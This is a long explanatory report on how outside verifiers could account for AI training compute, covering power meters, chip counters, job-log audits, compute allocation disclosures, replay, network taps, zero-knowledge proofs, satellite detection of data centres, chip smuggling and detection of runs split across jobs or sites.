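Even where a facility has good power meters, readings from individual chips help account for idle time. Suppose the chips in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators are idle 15% of the time, in gaps scattered across every hall. A hall's power meter might register a slightly lower total, but the same total could come from all the chips working less intensively. The 15% would therefore remain unexplained, and an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 12.9%. Trustworthy counters would show when each chip was idle, so the verifier could subtract the gaps.

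A facility meter can in turn help check the counters, because the power the chips report can't exceed what the building supplies. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar comparison on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. During some disguised training, the difference was 180–230 watts because other parts of the computer, which the GPU's counters don't measure, were working harder.

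On a large server, the comparison is less precise. Kocher and colleagues found that the built-in sensors on their four-GPU server left out 783 watts of power use when the server was idle and 941 watts during a stress test. The 158-watt difference is about 40 watts per GPU, so small false readings could pass unnoticed.

Counters can also locate work that a facility meter only detects. If a switchboard's power draw fluctuates in a pattern typical of training, readings from the chips it supplies could show which ones were active, when they started and stopped, and whether their activity resembled training. The verifier could then compare those chips and times with the jobs the operator declared. But counters can't show whether text was generated for reinforcement learning or for a customer.

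## Job logs, sampled re-execution and independent audits

Meters and counters can show that chips were busy, but a verifier needs software records to learn which jobs they were running. These records start with the job scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs. Slurm, a scheduler many supercomputers use, records who submitted each job, which machines and how many accelerators it received, when it started and ended, and whether it finished or failed. It doesn't normally record how many tokens a training job processed or what the job was for. A service that answers customers may appear as a single job lasting weeks, because only the serving software records individual requests.

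### Reconciling three ledgers

An auditor can compare three accounts of the same period:

- the inventory: installed chips multiplied by the hours in the period
- the job log: GPU-hours logged to jobs, plus GPU-hours logged as idle
- the energy: the readings of the facility meters

The chip-hours logged for jobs and the idle chip-hours should add up to the total chip-hours available, because every chip either had a job or was idle. Electricity use should be close to what those jobs and idle chips would normally use.

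Over two weeks (336 hours), the 83,000 accelerators at Meta's site provide 27.9 million GPU-hours. If each can sustain 10^15 FLOP per second, the site could perform 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, which is the threshold at which California's law applies.

Suppose the log assigns 25.9 million GPU-hours to jobs and lists the other 2.0 million, or 7%, as idle. The first two ledgers balance, but this doesn't prove that the idle chips were idle. Suppose also, for illustration, that a busy accelerator draws 800 W and an idle one 200 W. If the supposedly idle chips had been working, they would have used an extra 1.2 GWh, or 5.5% of the energy the log implies for all the accelerators. A switchboard meter would probably not reveal this, because a 10% error in estimating the energy used by other equipment on the same supply would be 2.7 GWh over two weeks.

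An auditor can use a panel meter to confirm that racks the operator has not switched on are idle, because they draw almost no power. If the idle hours are scattered among working chips, the auditor needs trustworthy counters instead.

| What happened | Inventory against job log | Job log against energy |
|---|---|---|
| The log omits a job | Hours missing | Energy too high |
| The log lists a job's hours as idle | No difference | Energy too high |
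| The log adds a hidden job's hours to a declared job | No difference | No difference, unless the two jobs draw different power |
| The log gives a job the wrong purpose | No difference | No difference |
| The inventory omits some chips | No difference | Energy too high, if the chips share the metered supply |

Reconciliation is better at finding missing work than mislabelled work. An operator that keeps all three ledgers can also make them agree, so an auditor would want to count the chips itself and take energy readings from a meter the operator doesn't control.

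### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Third-party auditors would verify the reports. The purpose is to make it possible to slow AI development deliberately and prove that it has slowed.

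The auditors would check that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other compute. Lifland argues that even rules that never mention compute depend on the second check. For instance, a company that has promised to wait before using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland reports medium confidence in the overall argument.

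In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could disclose their compute use. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Every entry would give the chip type and time window, and the other fields would depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Content of the entry | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
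| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Access key or login | Model, tokens and, if the company may keep it, the text | Whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens and, if the company may keep it, the text | Whether the text feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
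| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, tokens and, if the company may keep it, the text | The work it monitors |

The field recording whether text is used in training would fill the gap that chip counters leave in reinforcement learning. But entries for research and development contain no token count or utilisation figure. An auditor could use this database to add up the GPU-hours that went into a model, but would still need the training program's own logs to calculate its training compute in FLOP.

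The company would then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it improves AI models' capabilities. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, although no single conversion rate fits every number format. Finally, it would estimate idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, and a second version in which the company has moved most of its compute out of capabilities research.

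| Use | Ordinary allocation | Slower allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the text feeding into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish such a table every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

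At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has published a rough breakdown of its compute spending. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Serving customers accounted for at most 27%, and the outlet estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Without the job records behind the split, an outsider can't convert these shares into GPU-hours, let alone operations.

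### Testing the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to cheat. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most don't require anyone to lie. A company could rely on compute outside its own log or classify capabilities work as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even with these incentives to cheat.

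The 6% is a forecast for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. Still, we can work out what the figure would permit and require.

At Meta's site, 6% of two weeks' capacity is 1.67 million GPU-hours. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that is:

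1.67 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If the same share stayed hidden in every report, the hidden total would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after two reports and California's threshold of 10^26 after 17, or about eight months. Random errors would partly cancel, shrinking from 6% to about 1.2% over the 26 reports in a year. But classification errors are unlikely to be random, because a project mislabeled in one report will probably keep the wrong label in the next.

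Dean and Larsen's example lists 7% of compute as idle, so an auditor that took the company's word for idle time could not keep the error to 6%. If the auditor could confirm only half of the idle hours, the unconfirmed half would take up 3.5 percentage points of the allowed error, leaving 2.5 for every other mistake.

The project descriptions would help detect misclassification. If a tenth of the compute in the "other research" category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 descriptions would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. That category is 4% of the ordinary allocation, so the mislabelled compute would be only 0.4% of the company's total. Somebody would still have to recognise the problem from a description that the company wrote. The sample also doesn't cover idle time or customer service, which together make up 28% of the allocation.

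A 6% error is small enough that an account could still confirm a company has cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. It would be more of a problem in enforcing the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, because a company reporting 15% could be at 21%, which is 40% over the cap. An account that is accurate to 6% in GPU-hours also isn't accurate to 6% in training compute, because converting GPU-hours to operations requires knowing the chips' utilisation.

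The estimate therefore looks attainable only if auditors verify idle time independently and can check what happened inside individual jobs.

### Committing to records and repeating the work

An entry in a job log is an unverified claim, and an operator could rewrite it once an auditor starts asking questions. The operator can prevent this by sending the verifier a hash of each record straight away, as Shavit proposed for model weights. It must then produce matching data if the verifier later asks for the record.

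Hashing is standard cryptography, takes little compute and keeps the underlying data secret, although the operator has to store the data or be able to recreate them. But a hash commitment only proves that a record hasn't changed since the commitment was made, and the record may have been false from the start.

Re-execution tests whether the job log is true. The verifier picks some of the committed work at random and runs it again from the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the recorded result. This would also reduce the uncertainty left by a power reading, provided the verifier knows the clock speed.

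The computing time needed for re-execution depends on how much of the run the verifier repeats. The Apertus run saved a copy of the model about every 24 minutes, or roughly 3,500 intervals in total. Repeating one interval on 4,096 chips would take about 1,640 GPU-hours, so repeating 30 would take about 49,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the run. As with the 30 project descriptions, that sample would have a 96% chance of including a false interval if a tenth of them were false. The operator would have to keep every copy until the verifier had chosen which intervals to repeat. The verifier's computers would also have to handle the model's weights and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

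A successful replay confirms that the declared computation produces the declared result. It gives a verified count of model operations, which both the compute balance and the power formulas need, but it doesn't show what else the chips did.

### Results that do not reproduce exactly

Running the same program twice on AI chips can give slightly different numbers, because chips round after each addition and the order of additions can change. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 4 and then another 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. If honest replays differ from the record, a verifier can't treat every mismatch as evidence of cheating, and an operator can hide information in the differences.

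In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that operators can solve this problem by recording the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which together determine the order of additions. When a company serves a model, only the batch size keeps changing, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The operator also has to avoid calculations in which chips add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

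With these details, a verifier can reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware, by imitating the original chip's arithmetic in software. Cankaya has done this for a language model with 4 billion parameters, using a program not yet optimised for speed. Statistical tests that tolerate small differences can also show whether the declared model probably produced a given text, but they leave the operator some room to hide information.

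Some mismatches will still have innocent causes, such as a memory error or a fault in the auditing software. If one honest replay in 10,000 failed, a verifier that ran 10,000 a day would have to resolve about one false alarm a day. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was accidental or deliberate. The working paper doesn't specify that procedure, because it is partly a political question.

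### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, which gives the verifier a record that doesn't depend on the operator's software. The tap can send the verifier hashes of the traffic while the operator keeps the traffic itself, so the contents stay secret unless the verifier selects them for checking.

Taps at the site boundary are the easiest to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, to make it infeasible for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of the building. Someone could still use a hidden channel, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya's working paper suggests that limiting such channels to less than a few kilobits per second is much more realistic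 than eliminating them.

Sending out a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers at one kilobit per second would take about 35 years. But a channel that slow could still carry roughly 20 words of text per second, so an operator might keep a hidden model inside the site and smuggle out only its answers. Storage drives carried by people would also bypass the taps, so the verifier would have to monitor who enters and leaves.

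Taps between chips can detect hidden training more directly. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya describes what a tap could observe on each of a data centre's networks. The management network carries instructions, training scripts, user prompts and model answers. The storage network carries datasets and saved copies of models. The network linking the accelerators carries the intermediate results and updates they exchange during training, so a verifier that monitored it could rule out undeclared jobs that needed those links.

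Taps on the links between racks would miss traffic within a rack. This gap may be acceptable because a single rack can do little training. A compute rack at Meta's site holds 36 accelerators, which at 10^15 FLOP per second each could perform only 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. A larger hidden run in that time would have to use monitored links.

Cankaya estimates that taps at the site boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, compared with about 0.2–1.5% for taps between chips. Taps between chips would cost more because the chips exchange so much data so quickly, and these taps would probably have to sample the traffic. The basic hardware is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, taps its trading network to time-stamp and record traffic.

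Some parts are less mature. A passive tap on an optical cable takes some of the light, and nobody has established whether the fastest links can lose that much and still work. Copper cables, common inside racks, need more complex devices that would take at least a year to develop. A tap used by two rival governments must also be secure against both.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince a verifier that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. The verifier wouldn't have to run the operator's model, so the two sides wouldn't need a shared facility for handling secrets.

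Zero-knowledge proofs are difficult to use because they take so much computing time. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. At half its rated peak, the same chip would run the pass itself in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

Proving a random sample of requests takes less computing power than proving all of them. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, and 100 more GPUs produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs are valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take an estimated 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet.

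These figures are for inference, not training. Current proof systems work with whole numbers, and proving the exact rounded arithmetic of an AI chip is still unsolved. Most systems hide the model's weights but have to reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers. A valid proof shows that a result follows from certain inputs, but not which chips did the calculation or when, so a verifier would have to combine it with hashes from network taps to account for compute.

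| Method | Cost | Maturity | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records committed in advance | Hashing and storage | Standard cryptography | The records behind the hashes |
| Random re-execution | The share of work repeated, such as 0.8% for 30 Apertus intervals | Exact replay shown for a small model | Weights, training data and users' text |
| Taps at the site boundary | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost | Commercial parts, but no proven design for rival states | Contents of the traffic |
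| Taps between chips | About 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost | Fast optical links and copper cables unresolved | Intermediate results and model updates |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Over 2,000 times the work proved, in the 13-billion-parameter test | Research prototypes | Weights and, if possible, architecture |

### Combining the checks

The MIRI working paper joins most of these methods into one system for states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. It works in five steps:

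1. Taps around each group of servers hash all the traffic that enters or leaves. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps send the verifier nothing else.
2. The verifier later chooses hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room in the operator's building.
3. The operator supplies the matching data and the details needed for an exact replay.
4. Three small computer clusters, from the operator, the verifier and a third party, each repeat the work and check it against the agreed rules.
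5. The clusters release a result only if they agree, and the result normally contains little more than the chosen hashes.

The verifier can use powerful chips for the replay without trusting them. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so they can't fake a match and have to do the calculation. Cankaya prefers this arrangement to designing a chip that both sides trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent thirty years trying to do that and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

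The design suits serving better than training. A model that answers users can run on a few hundred accelerators, and taps can surround each group. Monitoring a large training run requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it. The first practical use may therefore be to confirm that halls declared as serving users did so. Serving takes 52% of the company's compute in Dean and Larsen's slower allocation, so this check would account for about half of the capacity without any monitoring of training.

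Cankaya also doubts that a verified training-compute total would be enough for an agreement between rivals, because it reveals little about what a model is for or how people use it. The system therefore aims to identify every forward pass. The evidence that identifies those passes would also support a compute total, but a regulator that needs only the total could rely on less evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe a broader combination of six layers. The first uses security features in the chips. The second and third use separate devices, namely network taps and sensors for physical signals such as power. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. In a full implementation, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one failed.

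The benefit of combining layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But chips missing from the inventory would probably have no taps, sensors or trustworthy logs, so all three technical layers would fail together and only people could reveal the violation.

No complete system for verifying AI workloads exists yet, and *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them be switched on again.

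### Secrecy, cost and independence

Daley's objection that more assurance exposes more information applies to audits as well as meters. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But the isolated room contains the verifier's computers, which work directly on the operator's weights, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A verifier's machine could also leak one bit at a time through deliberate failures. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures and notes that the room might hold only three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

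Cankaya favors storing records because a verifier could re-examine them with newer software, so a cheating operator would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. Daley, however, warns that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets inspectors infer more than they need to know. Strict limits on what information can leave the room reduce this risk, but the two sides would have to renegotiate them whenever the software changed.

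Cankaya thinks a monitoring system will be acceptable if it adds less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware. Boundary taps and modest re-execution would meet the stricter target, but taps between chips might not. Sampling costs grow slowly with fleet size because the number of checks needed to rule out a given percentage of false records doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, although a smaller percentage must be ruled out in a larger fleet.

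An auditor that works for a single company could avoid much of this process by reading the job records under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 of AI model use in an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 813, a California bill, would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028.

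### Misclassified and divided work

Exact replay can confirm what a job computed, but not why the company ran it. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline. Research on making a model safer, for example, may also make it more useful. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This reduces the incentive to relabel projects as safety work, though somebody still has to judge whether a project improves capabilities.

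Treating one run as several is the more important mistake in a report on training compute. An operator could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into ten jobs of 10^25 and log each as a separate project. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examine how developers could split or modify work to avoid regulation, and they think cloud providers could probably detect it.

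Committed records would make it easier to detect a training run split into several jobs. If each job starts from the weights the previous one saved, the hashes of the saved and starting weights will match, and an auditor can add up the jobs' compute. If the operator alters the weights between jobs to break the match, replaying the recorded inputs will not reproduce the new starting weights, which will remain unexplained until the operator produces a record of the work that changed them.

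## Undeclared chips and sites: what can be found from outside

All the checks described so far start with chips the verifier knows about. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 accelerators and the verifier has perfect records for every one. Another 12,900 accelerators in a building the operator never mentioned could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and nothing in the declared halls would look different. The verifier therefore needs an estimate of total capacity that doesn't come from the operator. It can look for the buildings, which need a lot of power and cooling, or count the chips as manufacturers sell them.

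### Finding and measuring data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds AI data centres and estimates their size for a public database. The group's staff follow up company announcements, news reports and local permits, then examine satellite images. They look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each.

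The electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of their power:

Computing power in MW = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit document implies 212 MW.

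Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, but its staff had used the same cases to tune the model. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

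Converting a site's power into a chip count adds more uncertainty. Unless the company has disclosed its hardware, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. The resulting estimate is too rough to check a declared count. If a site declares 100,000 accelerators, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 can't rule out 140,000. The extra 40,000 would be three times as many as the hidden run needs.

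Satellite images are better for checking claims about a site's construction than about its operation, because a running site changes little when seen from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. Thermal imaging might reveal more about running sites, and a satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the report leaves that method to future research.

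On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. But a verifier with only this database could not locate the remainder, which the interval puts at 21–70% of the total.

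Finding a site also doesn't identify its user. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with more computing capacity than Huawei's largest site, and says only that the chips there possibly belong to ByteDance. The verifier needs to know the user because an operator's fleet includes the chips it rents from others.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an outsider can work out about a site in a country that publishes little. Huawei began clearing the land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. Epoch AI's staff judged when each building started operating from signs such as coloured streaks on the cooling fans in satellite images. The streaks appear when a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, the staff saw water vapour above one building but not above another, where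 a crane was still standing, and concluded that the second was not yet fully in use.

By August 2026, three buildings were operating. Epoch AI estimates that they use 170 MW for computing and hold chips with the combined peak 8-bit speed of 81,000 NVIDIA H100s. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, gives the estimated hardware as 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. It puts the cooling capacity at 286 MW, including capacity for a fourth building that has not opened. Epoch AI compared its estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

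Cooling capacity shows how many chips a building could hold, which may be more than it does hold. Epoch AI therefore multiplied its figures by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents, about 26,000 more than under the 76% assumption, which a satellite can't check.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100s are still about twice the 38,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Even if that estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the site has 58,000. A verifier could therefore be fairly confident that the site is capable of such a run, but would need other evidence to find out whether one took place.

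### The gas turbines in Memphis

A verifier could try to find large sites through the electricity grid, since a utility knows how much power it supplies to each customer. In Memphis, the local utility published the locations of two substations at xAI's Colossus site, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from satellite images that a third substation, about as large as the 150 MW one, would also provide 150 MW. The utility's later announcement was consistent with this.

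The site also got power from gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI's permits covered 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight commissioned to inspect the site showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July, it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The utility was supplying xAI's Memphis site with 150 MW in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site already had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February. Data that Globaia republishes for a smaller xAI cluster in Atlanta imply about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, so the Memphis chips would have needed about 300 MW at full load. A verifier who estimated the number of chips from the utility's supply would have found only about half of them. The permits would have helped, but they listed fewer than half of the site's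 turbines. Meters on the switchboards inside the site would measure power from every source.

### Counting chips from sales and customs records

Every chip has a manufacturer and a first buyer, so a verifier can compare deliveries with declarations. If a manufacturer's records show that an operator received 113,000 accelerators and the operator declares 100,000, the missing 13,000 are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The comparison is simplest when the operator buys directly from the manufacturer and keeps the chips. A registry that records each chip's serial number, owner and location at every sale could extend the comparison to chips that change hands.

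Estimates for a whole country are much less exact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the chips available to Chinese companies. One analyst added up shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and foreign cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services and training need, and got 2.8 million. They did not share their results beforehand, but the second analyst acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

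The second estimate depends heavily on what share of the fleet is working at any moment. It starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes a share of 20%. The analyst considers 10–30% plausible, which would give a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million for 2026, including about 1 million chips that Chinese companies used remotely in other countries.

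A hidden run on 38,000 H100s would use 1.4% of a fleet of 2.7 million. These estimates differ by far more than that, so a national count can't show whether that many chips are missing.

Customs and trade records can identify particular diversions. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS found $13.4 million of restricted NVIDIA chips moving through regional trade routes. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the $4.6 billion is the total of its purchases, not an estimate of what reached China.

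Epoch AI's cost model assumes $26 billion for servers and networks per gigawatt of computing power. On that basis, the $13.4 million in specifically identified shipments buys about half a megawatt, or some 340 H100s, which is less than 1% of the number needed for the run. The $4.6 billion in purchases still under investigation buys 177 MW, or about 117,000 H100s, which could be three times the number needed.

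Other reports suggest that smugglers move large numbers of chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. By the same cost model, that is about 25,000 H100s. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Smugglers usually go through a shell company in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on.

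People involved in the trade may know more than any database records. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to. The bill went to the House in May 2026.

### Checking where a chip is

Sales records show where a chip went first, and location verification can test whether it is still there. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the round-trip delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Congestion can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away than it is.

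A chip's reply locates it precisely enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not to tell a declared data hall from an undeclared one in the next town. A missing reply gives the verifier a specific chip to ask about. The operator may have a harmless explanation, such as a broken server, so someone has to check in person.

NVIDIA already offers software that does part of this. Its Fleet Intelligence service collects readings from a program on the customer's servers and can report where the processors are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, the service works with the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the last two.

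On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The US government could then use it to check where chips are during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half as many as xAI's Memphis site had in early 2025.

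### The Chip Security Act and the rule on remote access

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for chips that leave the United States. The version introduced in May 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

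The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not passed it by 4 December 2026, but was close. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

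Even if the act becomes law, it would leave large gaps for a verifier of training compute. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest sites are, or the Huawei chips at Horinger. A chip's location also would not show who was using it.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the last problem for one group of users. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre can also need a licence to start using its existing chips for such a customer. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license the remote access itself. The chips Chinese companies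 use abroad make up over a fifth of the Institute for Progress's total for China, so licence applications could fill in an important part of the inventory. They would record who intended to use the chips, but not how much computation each customer did.

### One run across several sites

A verifier that finds every site could still miss a run if each site held only part of it. Seferis and Fist call splitting a run this way "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. A developer might train a model in stages with different cloud providers, or train copies of it at several sites at once and combine their updates.

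Some developers already train across data centres. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster in operation, but treated Google separately because of its expertise in training across several sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and the efficiency figure doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on the network.

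Other researchers have tried to train models over ordinary connections by exchanging updates less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that cut communication by a factor of about 500 and produced models about as good as standard training would. The models had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest set-up had 32 H100s in four servers. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about a thousand times as many chips.

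Seferis and Fist designed a detection method for cloud providers and argued from its logic that it should work. They did not test it on real or simulated workloads. Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
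- Providers verify their customers' identities.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so forcing a hidden run to take three years or more is good enough.

The sharing of information is the main obstacle, because it exists only in part and would need agreement between governments.

The method first sorts individual jobs by comparing three measures with thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, so that the method still catches smaller pieces of a run. They argue that someone disguising a training job can add activity to it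 but can't reduce the computation, speed or communication that training needs.

The second step adds up the compute from all of one customer's potential training jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined rate of compute is high enough to finish a frontier model within three to four years, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

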